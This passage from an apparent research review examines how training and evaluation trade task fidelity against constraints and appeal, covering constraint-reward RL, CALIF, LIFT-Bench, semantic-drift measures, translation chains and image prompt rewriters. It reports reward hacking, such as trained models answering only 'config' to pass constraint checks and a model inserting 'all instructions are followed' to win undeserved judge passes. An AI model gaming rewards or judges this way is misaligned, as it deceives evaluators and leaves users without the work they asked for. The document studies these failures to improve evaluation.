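Training on the constraint reward alone lowered quality in all five setups. On prompts where a model had failed the constraint before training and met it afterward, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after, so training also harmed answers that already had the right form. In one case, the user asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The starting model wrote a good explanation that met the constraint, but the trained model replied only "config".

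The ComplexBench results suggest that a judge's preference for longer answers does not fully explain this. Tülu 3's score for format rose from 51.4 to 55.4, while its score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.9 to 50.0.

Here one part of fidelity displaced another, because the reward covered the constraints but not the task. Appeal did not crowd out fidelity, since the constraint training didn't reward appeal and it is hard to believe that anyone would like the answer "config". An evaluator who finds that fidelity fell after training therefore can't assume that appeal was the cause. An evaluator who scores only constraints may report that fidelity rose when it fell for the request as a whole.

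Publicly released models show a similar pattern. The developers of the open OLMo 3 models published versions from successive stages of training, which let Yoon and colleagues compare three models after direct preference optimization and again after RLVR. In all three pairs, the RLVR version met more constraints, but the judge rated its answers lower. Each pair shares a starting point, which makes the comparison much better than one between rival companies' models. The five controlled runs are still stronger evidence, because OLMo 3's RLVR stage also trained other skills and the constraint reward may not explain the whole change.

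### A reward with three regions

In an earlier remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues kept the program's reward but also had a general reward model score the appeal of every answer the program rewarded. A score above a threshold added 1 point, and a lower score subtracted 0.5. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies for overall quality, Tülu 3 scored 33.5 before constraint training, 21.3 after constraint training alone, and 31.6 with the mixed reward. On IFBench, it scored 25.5 before training, 44.6 after constraint training alone, and about 30 with the mixed reward. Here, optimizing partly for appeal seems to have helped the model keep doing the task.

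Dropping the program's checks altogether would also be a mistake. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) found that a model's IFEval score fell from 71.7 to 67.5 when they trained it on a learned reward without those checks.

The corrected reward from Yoon and colleagues, which they call CALIF, needs no extra judge or reward model. It uses the starting model to estimate whether an answer looks like a natural response to the task. For an answer y with |y| tokens and a task x, the estimate is the average log-probability per token:

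ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) Σ_t log π_start(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here y_t is token number t, y_<t is everything before it, and π_start is the probability that the starting model gives to that token. An ℓ of −1 means a typical probability of e^(−1), or about 37%, per token. An ℓ of −6 means about 0.25% per token, so the starting model gives the text a very low probability as an answer to the task.

The method then works as follows:

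1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The researchers compute ℓ for both answers, using the task alone. The answer written under constraints gives the lower bound, ℓ_0, and the unconstrained answer gives the upper bound, ℓ_1.
3. During training, they compute ℓ for each new answer and find its region.
4. The reward depends on the region and on v, the share of constraints that the answer meets.

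| Region | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ_0 | v | The answer may do the task worse than the starting model did, so it gets no bonus |
| ℓ from ℓ_0 to ℓ_1 | v + 0.1, if v is above 0 | The answer meets constraints and still looks like a response to the task |
| ℓ above ℓ_1 | 0 | The text is suspiciously predictable and may be repetitive |

Suppose ℓ_0 is −1.5, ℓ_1 is −0.9, and three answers meet every constraint. A reply of "config" with an ℓ of −6 gets 1. A proper explanation with an ℓ of −1.2 gets 1.1, and a paragraph that repeats one sentence, with an ℓ of −0.3, gets 0. If ℓ_0 is greater than ℓ_1, no answer gets the 0.1 bonus, and any answer with an ℓ above ℓ_1 still gets 0.

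Training compares eight answers to the same prompt, so even a bonus of 0.1 can determine which of two passing answers is favored. The incentive to put the constraints ahead of the task remains, because a reply of "config" that passes still scores higher than a good explanation that meets none of the constraints.

Removing either bound lowered quality. Qwen3-1.7B started with a quality rating of 3.98 and finished at 4.01 with the full method, 2.16 without the lower bound, and 3.51 without the upper bound. When Yoon and colleagues instead gave higher rewards for higher likelihood, quality fell to 1.91 and the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition.

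They also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which is normally used to keep the tuned model close to the starting model. A penalty strong enough to restore the original quality raised the constraint score only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF reached 28.8%.

Averaged over the five setups, CALIF improved constraint scores by less than half as much as the simple reward did. Part of the difference came from answers like "config", so losing that part matters little. Across AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, the models trained with CALIF beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained on constraints alone did so in only 14. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so how well the method works on much larger ones is still unknown.

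### Putting the task into the test

A test can make this failure harder to miss by scoring the task along with the constraints. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, do this in LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 document-writing requests. Most come with an outline and attach requirements to particular sections. One asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, whose section on history must

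- explain the championships' importance to the sport;
- trace their origins to the first official tournament;
- use the word "tournament" at least three times;
- be in German.

A judge model checks the first two requirements, and programs check the last two. Both evaluate only that section. The example also shows a hazard of generating requests automatically. The German word for "tournament" is "Turnier", so a natural German text might not contain the English word.

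For requests with an outline, the score is

0.1 × (share of structure requirements met) + 0.9 × (share of all other requirements met).

Goldstein and colleagues expect a score close to zero for a reply that satisfies the formatting but isn't a meaningful document, though their formula doesn't guarantee this. If every section had the four requirements above, a reply could follow the outline, meet the two requirements that programs check, ignore the two that are judged, and still score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A separate score for the judged requirements would show the problem.

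Kimi K3 had the highest overall score, 0.90, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 0.87 and GPT-5.5 with 0.84. GPT-5.5 scored highest on requests with outlines, at 0.96, but only 0.71 on requests without them, where every requirement applies to the whole text.

The absolute scores are probably too high, because the judge is lenient. On 305 items that people had labeled, it caught 33 of the 78 failures, or 42%. When it had to find the relevant passage in the full document, it caught only 10. In early training runs by He and colleagues, a model learned to get undeserved passes by adding lines such as "all instructions are followed". They trained a better judge and added a question to each rubric about whether the reply contained such self-praise.

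LIFT-Bench's scoring has worked well as a training reward. Goldstein and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with it and another with Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint checks. With the constraint checks, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. When asked for a chapter of alternate history about China's 1911 revolution with no word used more than four times, this model replied "China" and received full marks. By the end of training, 38% of its answers were shorter than 30 words and still earned a reward of at least 0.8, compared with none under the LIFT reward. The two sets of training prompts also differed in topic, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

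### Holding quality steady

Another approach keeps the answers roughly equal in quality, so that only the constraint separates them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models and judge models this way. For each of 160 prompts with a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", the model scores four answers, only one of which meets the constraint. It passes if it scores that answer highest, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

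All four answers come from the same assistant. If a weaker assistant had written the one that met the constraint, preferring another answer could be reasonable, and the test couldn't distinguish that preference from a failure to notice the constraint. Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't spoiled the answer. They removed the harshest constraints, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet, because these lowered quality too much.

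This makes a wrong choice easier to interpret, but it excludes the requests on which the task and the constraint conflict most. *RewardBench 2* therefore tests whether a scorer can tell if an answer meets the constraints, but not how it would weigh them against the task. Many scorers can't tell reliably. The top reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the right answer on 66.3% of the constraint questions, compared with 96.7% of the safety questions. Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, picked the right answer on 41.9% of the constraint questions. A developer who trains on such scores would benefit from keeping a program that checks the constraints.

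### Reporting two scores

An evaluator can score every answer twice. A program checks the constraints where it can, and a judge or a person answers a separate list of questions about the task. Whoever scores the task should see the constraints too, so that they don't penalize a brevity the user wanted. The report then needs three figures:

- the share of answers that meet every constraint;
- the share that do the task, by a standard fixed in advance;
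- the share that do both.

The third figure is necessary because it can't be calculated from the first two. If 80% of answers meet the constraints and 80% do the task, the share that do both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

Averaging the scores can reverse the ranking of two answers. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, a user asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The table shows the constraint score as 0 or 1 and the judge's quality rating divided by 10.

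| Reply | Constraint | Task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model: four definitions, no "!?!?" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trained on constraints alone: the four terms after "!?!?", no definitions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Trained with CALIF: four definitions after "!?!?" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

The reply that defines nothing has an average score more than twice as high as the one that defines all four terms but leaves out the "!?!?". The average is also misleading for the five setups. Training on constraints alone raises the average of the two scores from 0.36 to 0.37, although the quality of the answers fell by about a third.

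## Measuring drift when a system rewrites or edits

Users often ask a system to change a text without changing its meaning, such as by fixing the grammar, polishing a paragraph or translating a report. Image services also rewrite prompts without being asked. In all these cases, most requirements concern what should stay the same, so the evaluator has to measure semantic drift between the old text and the new one.

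### Five measures on one sentence pair

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to polish a claim that a drug "may reduce risk in some patients", and the assistant changes it to say that the drug "reduces risk in patients". Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. In this example, that situation is one where the drug does nothing, which is compatible with the original claim but not with the polished one.

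*Word overlap* compares the words in the two texts. The phrases share "risk", "in" and "patients", which are three of the rewrite's four words and three of the source's six. ROUGE-1, a common overlap score, can take the harmonic mean of these two shares, which is 0.60. A harmless paraphrase, "could lower risk for certain patients", shares two of its six words with the source and scores 0.33. The altered claim therefore scores higher than the faithful paraphrase.

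*Embedding distance* is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity that CLIPScore uses, but computed between two texts instead of an image and a text. All three phrases are about a drug that lowers patients' risk, so an embedding model might give both rewrites the same similarity to the source, say 0.9.

*Entailment in each direction* extends the claim-by-claim check for summaries, which tests only whether the source supports the new text. If "the drug may reduce risk in some patients" is rewritten as "the drug reduces patients' risk," the rewrite entails the source, but the source doesn't entail the rewrite. The rewrite has strengthened or added a claim if only it entails the source, and weakened or dropped one if only the source entails it.

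*Question-answering overlap* compares a model's answers to the same questions about each text. Asked "What might the drug reduce?", the model answers "risk" for both. Asked "In whom?", it answers "some patients" for one and "patients" for the other, which a lenient comparison would count as a match.

A *checklist of commitments* covers the words that set the strength of a claim by marking its modality ("may", "will"), frequency or quantity ("some", "often", "always"), or precision ("roughly", "exactly").

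| Measure | Result for the pair | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the harmless paraphrase | Heavy rewording and copying | Short words that change a claim |
| Embedding distance | Probably small (0.1, illustrative) | Changes of topic and large changes of style or content | Small changes in certainty or quantity |
| Entailment in each direction | Fails from source to rewrite, passes from rewrite to source | Claims that became stronger or weaker | Changes of tone, and which word caused the failure |
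| Question-answering overlap | Passes on "what", may pass on "in whom" | Changed names, objects and numbers | Anything that no question asks about |
| Checklist of commitments | Fails on modality and quantity; precision doesn't apply | Lost or added qualifiers | Changes that aren't on the list |

For documents with a fixed structure, a program can compare the parts directly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote a comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. It ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but heavily penalizes a change to 800 g. None of the general-purpose similarity measures they tried on the same documents, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained more than 25% of the variation in these scores.

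### Essays edited by students and by models

To judge whether an edit changed too much, an evaluator needs to know how much a reasonable edit would change. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used people's own revisions as the comparison. Their main dataset has 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it.

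Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions:

- improve the essay in general;
- make only the necessary corrections;
- fix the grammar without changing the content;
- finish the essay;
- expand on its ideas.

They then computed an embedding for every draft and revision, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer, pointed in roughly the same direction and ended in an area that contained no human essay. The shifts were largest when the models finished or expanded the essays, as expected, but they were also large when the models were supposed to fix only the grammar.

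The researchers measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q give each word's share of the text before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

This measure is 0 when both texts use every word at the same rate, and it rises as their vocabularies diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When the models made general revisions, Claude Haiku distorted the essays least, with an average of 0.476. GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives.

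One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit made this tentative conclusion firm by dropping "perhaps", and added a new condition by saying the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

The experts' comments covered content as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar also received suggestions for larger changes. This probably doesn't explain the shifts, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that without the comments, the models' edits were more alike and emotional language increased even more.

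### What an embedding shift proves

An embedding reflects a text's topic, vocabulary, tone and length as well as its claims. A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate one of these because its axes follow the largest differences among the plotted texts. If three models all write in the same polished style, one axis may mostly measure polish.

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, used the same small embedding model, MiniLM, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was 0.90 for GPT, 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, while random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. He took this to confirm that the rewrites mainly changed style and kept the content.

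The two studies differ partly because they use different baselines. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' changes with a student's revision of the same essay, and van Nuenen compared the rewrites with unrelated texts. A rewrite can easily be closer to its source than an unrelated story is and still have lost every "perhaps". Formal vocabulary can also shift an essay's embedding a long way without changing its argument. A large embedding shift is therefore a reason to inspect the claims, but a small one is weak evidence that they were preserved.

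Abdulhai and colleagues' evidence that the edits changed conclusions comes from reading examples. A count of how many of the 86 conclusions had changed, made by readers who didn't know who had made each revision, would be more convincing. For the grammar edits, though, the word counts already show a departure from the request, because someone who asks for corrected grammar hasn't asked for new vocabulary, even if every argument remains intact.

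The researchers also looked at conclusions more directly by having 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Among the 27 who had it generate much of their text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. But these 27 chose to rely on the model, and people without a firm opinion may have been more likely to do so.

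Before using an embedding measure, an evaluator could test it on two sets of pairs, each pair made up of a source and a rewrite. The rewrites in the first set would change the style but keep every claim, while those in the second would change one claim and keep the style. If the measure places the first set of rewrites further from their sources than the second, it is tracking style.

### Planting a change to test the judge

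A judge model can compare claims instead of embeddings, but new wording may interfere with the comparison. Kaliutau tested this in November 2026 by making one known change in each of 80 passages. Forty changes affected modality, 29 a frequency or quantity, and 11 precision, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent".

Four judge models had to say whether each altered passage kept the source's meaning, under three conditions:

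- *Bare*: the passage differed from the source only in the planted change.
- *Rewrite*: Gemma 4 31B had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the sentence with the planted change word for word.
- *Checklist*: the judge saw the same rewrite, with added instructions to check qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causal claims.

The judges should have rejected every one of these passages. The table shows how often they approved them.

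| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, the rewriting raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist then cut them by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No passage moved in the opposite direction in either comparison.

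The judges sometimes detected the change. In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, and its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite. At least in this case, the checklist seems to have changed the judge's standard more than its ability to detect the difference.

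The size of the checklist's benefit is less certain. A review of 24 rewrites found possible changes beyond the planted one in 20 of them. Because the checklist requires the judge to reject any added or dropped claim, some rejections may have had nothing to do with the planted change. The experiment also included no fully reworded passages that kept the meaning, so a judge that rejected every rewrite would have scored perfectly. The acceptable examples were source passages with only a heading added, and GLM rejected 8 of these 77 with the checklist.

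Kaliutau had set criteria in advance for missing verdicts and for accuracy on control passages, and only three of the eight comparisons met them. The missing verdicts can't reverse any of the effects, because each effect would keep its direction even if every missing verdict had gone against it. A bigger limitation is that Gemma was the only rewriter. It also judged its own rewrites, and its high approval rate may partly reflect self-preference, although it was already the most lenient judge on the bare edits.

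An evaluator can copy the method with little effort by planting known changes in a few dozen passages, faithfully paraphrasing others, and reporting how many of each the judge approves. The faithful paraphrases would show whether a stricter checklist only makes the judge reject more passages of both kinds.

### Translation chains

A missed change matters more when another system works from the altered text. Kaliutau cites a study of health news in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it hadn't. Later writers often don't see the original qualifier.

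To measure drift in a chain, an evaluator feeds each output back in as the next input. Let x_0 be the original, x_t the version after t steps, and s a similarity score. Two curves are useful:

distance from the start = 1 − s(x_0, x_t)

size of the last step = 1 − s(x_(t−1), x_t).

The second curve can fall to zero while the first stays high. When this happens, the text has stopped changing but may be wrong.

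In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 documents each from news, book summaries and film scripts. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure the share of facts in each new English version that the original supported, and also tracked word overlap and embedding-based similarity.

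In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After the item had been translated into Thai and back ten times, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50 times, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. After 100, the compensation had gone to a small car. The number 50,000 stayed in the text throughout, so a check for matching numbers would have passed every version.

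On the news articles, Llama's factual score had an average slope of −0.004 per round trip through French and −0.018 through Thai. For Mistral, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes are useful for comparing languages, but they don't represent a steady decline. At a constant −0.038 per trip, a score that started at 1 would reach zero after 27 trips. In a harder test with four intermediate languages and a random choice of models, nearly all the loss came in the first ten iterations, with the score falling to 0.054 by the tenth and 0.04 by the hundredth.

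The researchers suggest that the loss is greater in languages that are rare in a model's training data. A French chain that mixed Mistral with another model did worse than either model alone, while a mixed Thai chain did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. The loss also occurred outside translation, when models were repeatedly instructed to rephrase a document while preserving its full meaning.

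Two changes slowed the loss in tests on 30 news articles. At a temperature close to zero, which makes the model almost always choose its most likely next word, the factual score dipped over the first two round trips through French and then stayed level, presumably because the chain reached a text that translated back into itself. A stricter prompt telling the model not to add, omit or modify any details also preserved more of the facts. Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for current large ones.

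### Edits that should cancel out

Laban and colleagues tested much larger models on work documents. They paired each edit with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into files by expense category and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect system would restore the original, so a program can score the result without a human-written reference. Each chain contained ten pairs, or 20 edits. The researchers also mixed related but irrelevant files in with the documents from the 52 fields.

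The table shows how much of the original survived, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows how much would remain after 20 edits, calculated by assuming that each pair of edits does the same proportional damage as the first. For GPT-5.4, that is 0.943^10, or 56%.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
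| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. All five lost less than they would have at a constant rate, perhaps because the fragile parts of a document break first. Results after the first two edits did not reliably predict later results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so evaluators should test long chains of edits if they expect them in use.

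How well the models preserved a document depended heavily on what kind it was. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, though Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and newer systems may do better.

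In a round-trip test, a system that ignored both instructions would return the original untouched and score 100, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models were attempting the edits. An evaluator who copies the method should also score the halfway version against the first instruction.

### Loops of pictures and captions

The same kind of chain can alternate between pictures and text. One model draws a prompt, another describes the picture, and the first draws the description. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* summarizes an experiment in which Stable Diffusion XL drew and LLaVA described. It started from 100 varied prompts of at most 30 words, including one about finding an old eight-page book in a forgotten language. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the researchers, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau,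 found that the pictures quickly converged on a few generic themes, such as atmospheric cityscapes. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reports 12 final styles. Neither more varied prompts nor more randomness prevented the convergence.

Those are older open models, but commercial ones have shown the same weakness. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 on prompts that each contained a single concept. After five rounds, that concept had vanished or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. If the risk was the same in each round, that is about 6% per round.

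Outputs in these loops can drift and still fit the original prompt. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop that began with "a happy day". The pictures moved from a wedding photo shoot to an ordinary garden walk, and all of them fitted the prompt. Each picture has to add details, and the ones included in the next caption become instructions for the next picture. A loop that starts from a picture stays much closer to its starting point, because a picture specifies more than a short text does. An evaluator who wants to measure lost requirements should therefore start with specific prompts and check every picture against the original checklist.

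Some changes show up only when an evaluator compares the mix of people across many pictures. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, ran loops that began with photographs or with prompts such as "a person feeling happy". The people in the pictures tended to become younger, and in the loops about emotions more of them looked female. Each picture would still get a perfect checklist score, because a young woman meets the request as well as anyone else.

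Dogan and colleagues stopped a loop once two consecutive captions, or two consecutive pictures, were similar enough. That rule finds where a loop settles, but it can't measure how far the result is from the request because it compares each caption or picture only with the previous one.

Repeated rewriting causes much less drift when the model still has the original request each round. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), a model rewrites the prompt after each picture, using the user's request and all earlier criticism. A Gemini judge then either passes the new picture or lists its faults. The first few corrections repaired the main errors, and further rounds added little. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make a system lose the request, and the chains that lost the most passed along only the latest version.

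### Prompts rewritten out of sight

When an image service rewrites a prompt before generating a picture, the user usually sees only the picture. OpenAI's revised otter prompt illustrates why an evaluator should score the picture against the original request, not the rewrite.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of score in *VisualPrompter*. They compared several prompt rewriters on about 1,000 prompts and four image generators. For each picture, a vision-language model answered questions about the original request. They also computed CLIPScore between each picture and the rewritten prompt, and used a separate model to predict how attractive people would find the pictures. The averages are below. The attractiveness scores cover only three of the generators.

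| Rewriter | Questions about the original request passed | CLIPScore against the prompt actually used | Predicted attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 31.71 | 5.52 |
| NeuroPrompts | 71.1% | 25.41 | 6.21 |
| Promptist | 72.2% | 31.77 | 6.01 |
| BeautifulPrompt | 51.1% | 31.63 | 6.14 |
| VisualPrompter | 78.4% | 32.69 | 5.81 |

BeautifulPrompt scores as well as no rewriting when its images are judged against its own rewritten prompts, but more than 23 points worse when they are judged against the user's original prompts. Wu and colleagues found that it tends to omit critical information from the prompt, so an image can match the rewrite and still lack something the user asked for. Part of the gap may arise because the first comparison used CLIPScore, a coarser measure than the list of questions used in the second. Scoring the images against both versions of the prompt with the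 same kind of checklist would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the omissions.

VisualPrompter's lead needs some discounting because the method finds missing elements by asking a Qwen model questions about a first picture, and the test uses the same kind of questions and a model from the same family. Part of the gain also comes from a second try. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, redrawing the failed prompts unchanged raised the score from 72.1% to 73.8%, while the full method raised it to 77.0%.

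All three older rewriters produced pictures that were more attractive but, on average, less faithful. When Wu and colleagues added NeuroPrompts' style keywords to their own prompts, attractiveness rose and fidelity fell noticeably. They warn that training on the attractiveness score may favor superficial features over meaning.

### Adding a reward for beauty

In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that warning. They trained a language model to rewrite prompts and left the image generators unchanged. For each prompt, the model produced five rewrites, a generator made an image from each, and a judge model compared the images in pairs. The researchers then trained the rewriter to favor winning rewrites over losing ones.

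The *general rewriter* learned from one reward for image quality, meaning few visual defects, and two for alignment with the original prompt. The *aesthetics rewriter* had the same three rewards plus one for visual appeal. With the generator FLUX.1-schnell, the added reward raised the win rate for aesthetics from 0.476 to 0.818 and lowered the win rate for alignment from 0.561 to 0.424.

These are win rates against DALL·E 3 on 500 prompts from real users, with GPT-4o as the judge. An alignment rate of 0.424 means that the pictures beat DALL·E 3's on alignment 42.4% of the time, not that they met 42.4% of their requirements or beat the general rewriter's pictures that often. To compare the rewritten prompts with the users' original ones, one also needs the same generators' win rates against DALL·E 3 without any rewriting.

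| Generator | Alignment: original prompt | Alignment: general rewriter | Alignment: aesthetics rewriter | Aesthetics: original prompt | Aesthetics: aesthetics rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.419 | 0.561 | 0.424 | 0.314 | 0.818 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.360 | 0.575 | 0.391 | 0.350 | 0.800 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.425 | 0.542 | 0.401 | 0.230 | 0.799 |
| JanusPro | 0.392 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.181 | 0.612 |

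All four generators scored lower on alignment with the aesthetics rewriter than with the general rewriter. Compared with the original prompts, the aesthetics rewriter slightly improved alignment for the two FLUX models and lowered it for Stable Diffusion and JanusPro. Stable Diffusion's drop was small and could easily be noise with 500 prompts, but JanusPro's drop of 7.5 points is hard to dismiss. For most of these generators, users of the aesthetics rewriter missed the alignment gain they could have had from the general rewriter, but weren't clearly worse off than with no rewriting.

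Chen and colleagues observed that the aesthetics rewriter often added objects and ornament that distracted from the main subject. The general rewriter also added things, and over six rounds of training it turned "city skyline in visual novel" into a futuristic city at dusk with neon-lit skyscrapers, anime-style characters and dialogue boxes. Its alignment rewards measure whether the picture contains what the user asked for, so they do little to discourage extras.

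People compared POET's pictures with those from the original prompts, and the rewriter had a win rate of 0.618 for alignment and 0.561 for aesthetics. The modest aesthetics figure suggests that they checked only the general rewriter, in which case GPT-4o's judgments are the only evidence that alignment fell with the aesthetics rewriter. But a bias toward attractive pictures in GPT-4o's alignment judgments would have favored the aesthetics rewriter, so it can't explain the fall.

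### Shifts that appeal caused and shifts that only coincide with it

POET gives the clearest causal evidence here, because its two rewriters differ only in whether they include an aesthetics reward. That reward is a likelier cause of the drop in alignment than dilution, although adding it did reduce alignment's share from two of three rewards to two of four. When Chen and colleagues instead removed the quality reward, leaving only the two alignment rewards, the alignment win rate barely moved, from 0.561 to 0.563. However, a Qwen model judged what was attractive in this experiment, and people's choices might have pulled the rewriter in a different direction.

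*VisualPrompter* compares older rewriters that were trained partly to raise an attractiveness score. This comparison is weaker evidence because the rewriters also differ in their data, their language models and how freely they may change a prompt. BeautifulPrompt lost by far the most fidelity without producing the most attractive pictures, which suggests that something besides training for appeal contributed to the loss.

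To explain the changes in the edited essays, Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may push models toward text that most readers find convincing, but they didn't test this. Van Nuenen's results rule out a simpler explanation for the changes in his stories, that the word "improve" in the prompt caused them. The models changed the style in the same direction when he asked them only to "rewrite" a story. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't reverse them.

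The study of essays about money suggests why training on approval might fail to correct such changes. People who relied heavily on the model said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written without AI. A reward based on their satisfaction would therefore have done little to train the model to preserve their voice.

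A pull toward what people like is a poor explanation for the drift in the translation chains. The same Llama model lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, which suggests that the loss depends on how well the model knows each language. In the image loops, atmospheric cityscapes may be common endpoints because people like them or because the training data contain so many. A loop run on a single version of a generator can't separate these two explanations.

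## Measuring appeal separately from fidelity

To learn whether people's tastes are causing a loss of fidelity, an evaluator has to measure appeal too. If the evaluator asks people which output they prefer, those who have seen the request will usually give some credit for following it. Their votes then partly reflect fidelity, so comparing the two will show a link that is partly built in.

| Method | What it captures | Main problem |
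|---|---|---|
| Votes by people who see the request | Everything the voter cares about, including whether the output did what was asked | One result for looks and fidelity together |
| Ratings by people who see only the output | Looks or style | Hard to use for text, since an answer makes little sense without its question |
| A model trained on people's choices | A prediction of what those people would choose | Repeats their mix of reasons and adds errors of its own |

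It also matters whether the voters wrote the request. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people typed prompts and then picked the better of two pictures or declared a tie. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict those picks, they scored 68.0%, while random guessing scored 56.8%. They didn't know what the user had in mind. Votes by hired raters are therefore only a rough guide to what the person who made the request would like.

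Hiding the prompt works well for pictures. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automate this approach, ranking 12 image generators separately for following the prompt and for aesthetics. They instruct the judge of prompt-following to ignore beauty, and they use a different model to score aesthetics. Stable Diffusion XL ranked last for following prompts but second for aesthetics. Across all 12 generators, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.10, or practically none. However, the rankings use different prompts, and people gave exactly the same verdict as the aesthetics model in only 76% of the sampled comparisons.

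When the outputs are text, an evaluator can show raters the request but have them compare only answers that meet the same requirements on a checklist. A preference between two such answers can't come from those requirements, but it may still reflect something the checklist leaves out, such as accuracy.

### Scorers trained on people's choices

Collecting votes is slow, so papers on image generation often report scores from a trained model instead. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on the choices people made on their website. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a data company. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) combined annotators' choices with the picks Midjourney users made among their own pictures.

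| Scorer | Who chose | Basis for the choice | Data |
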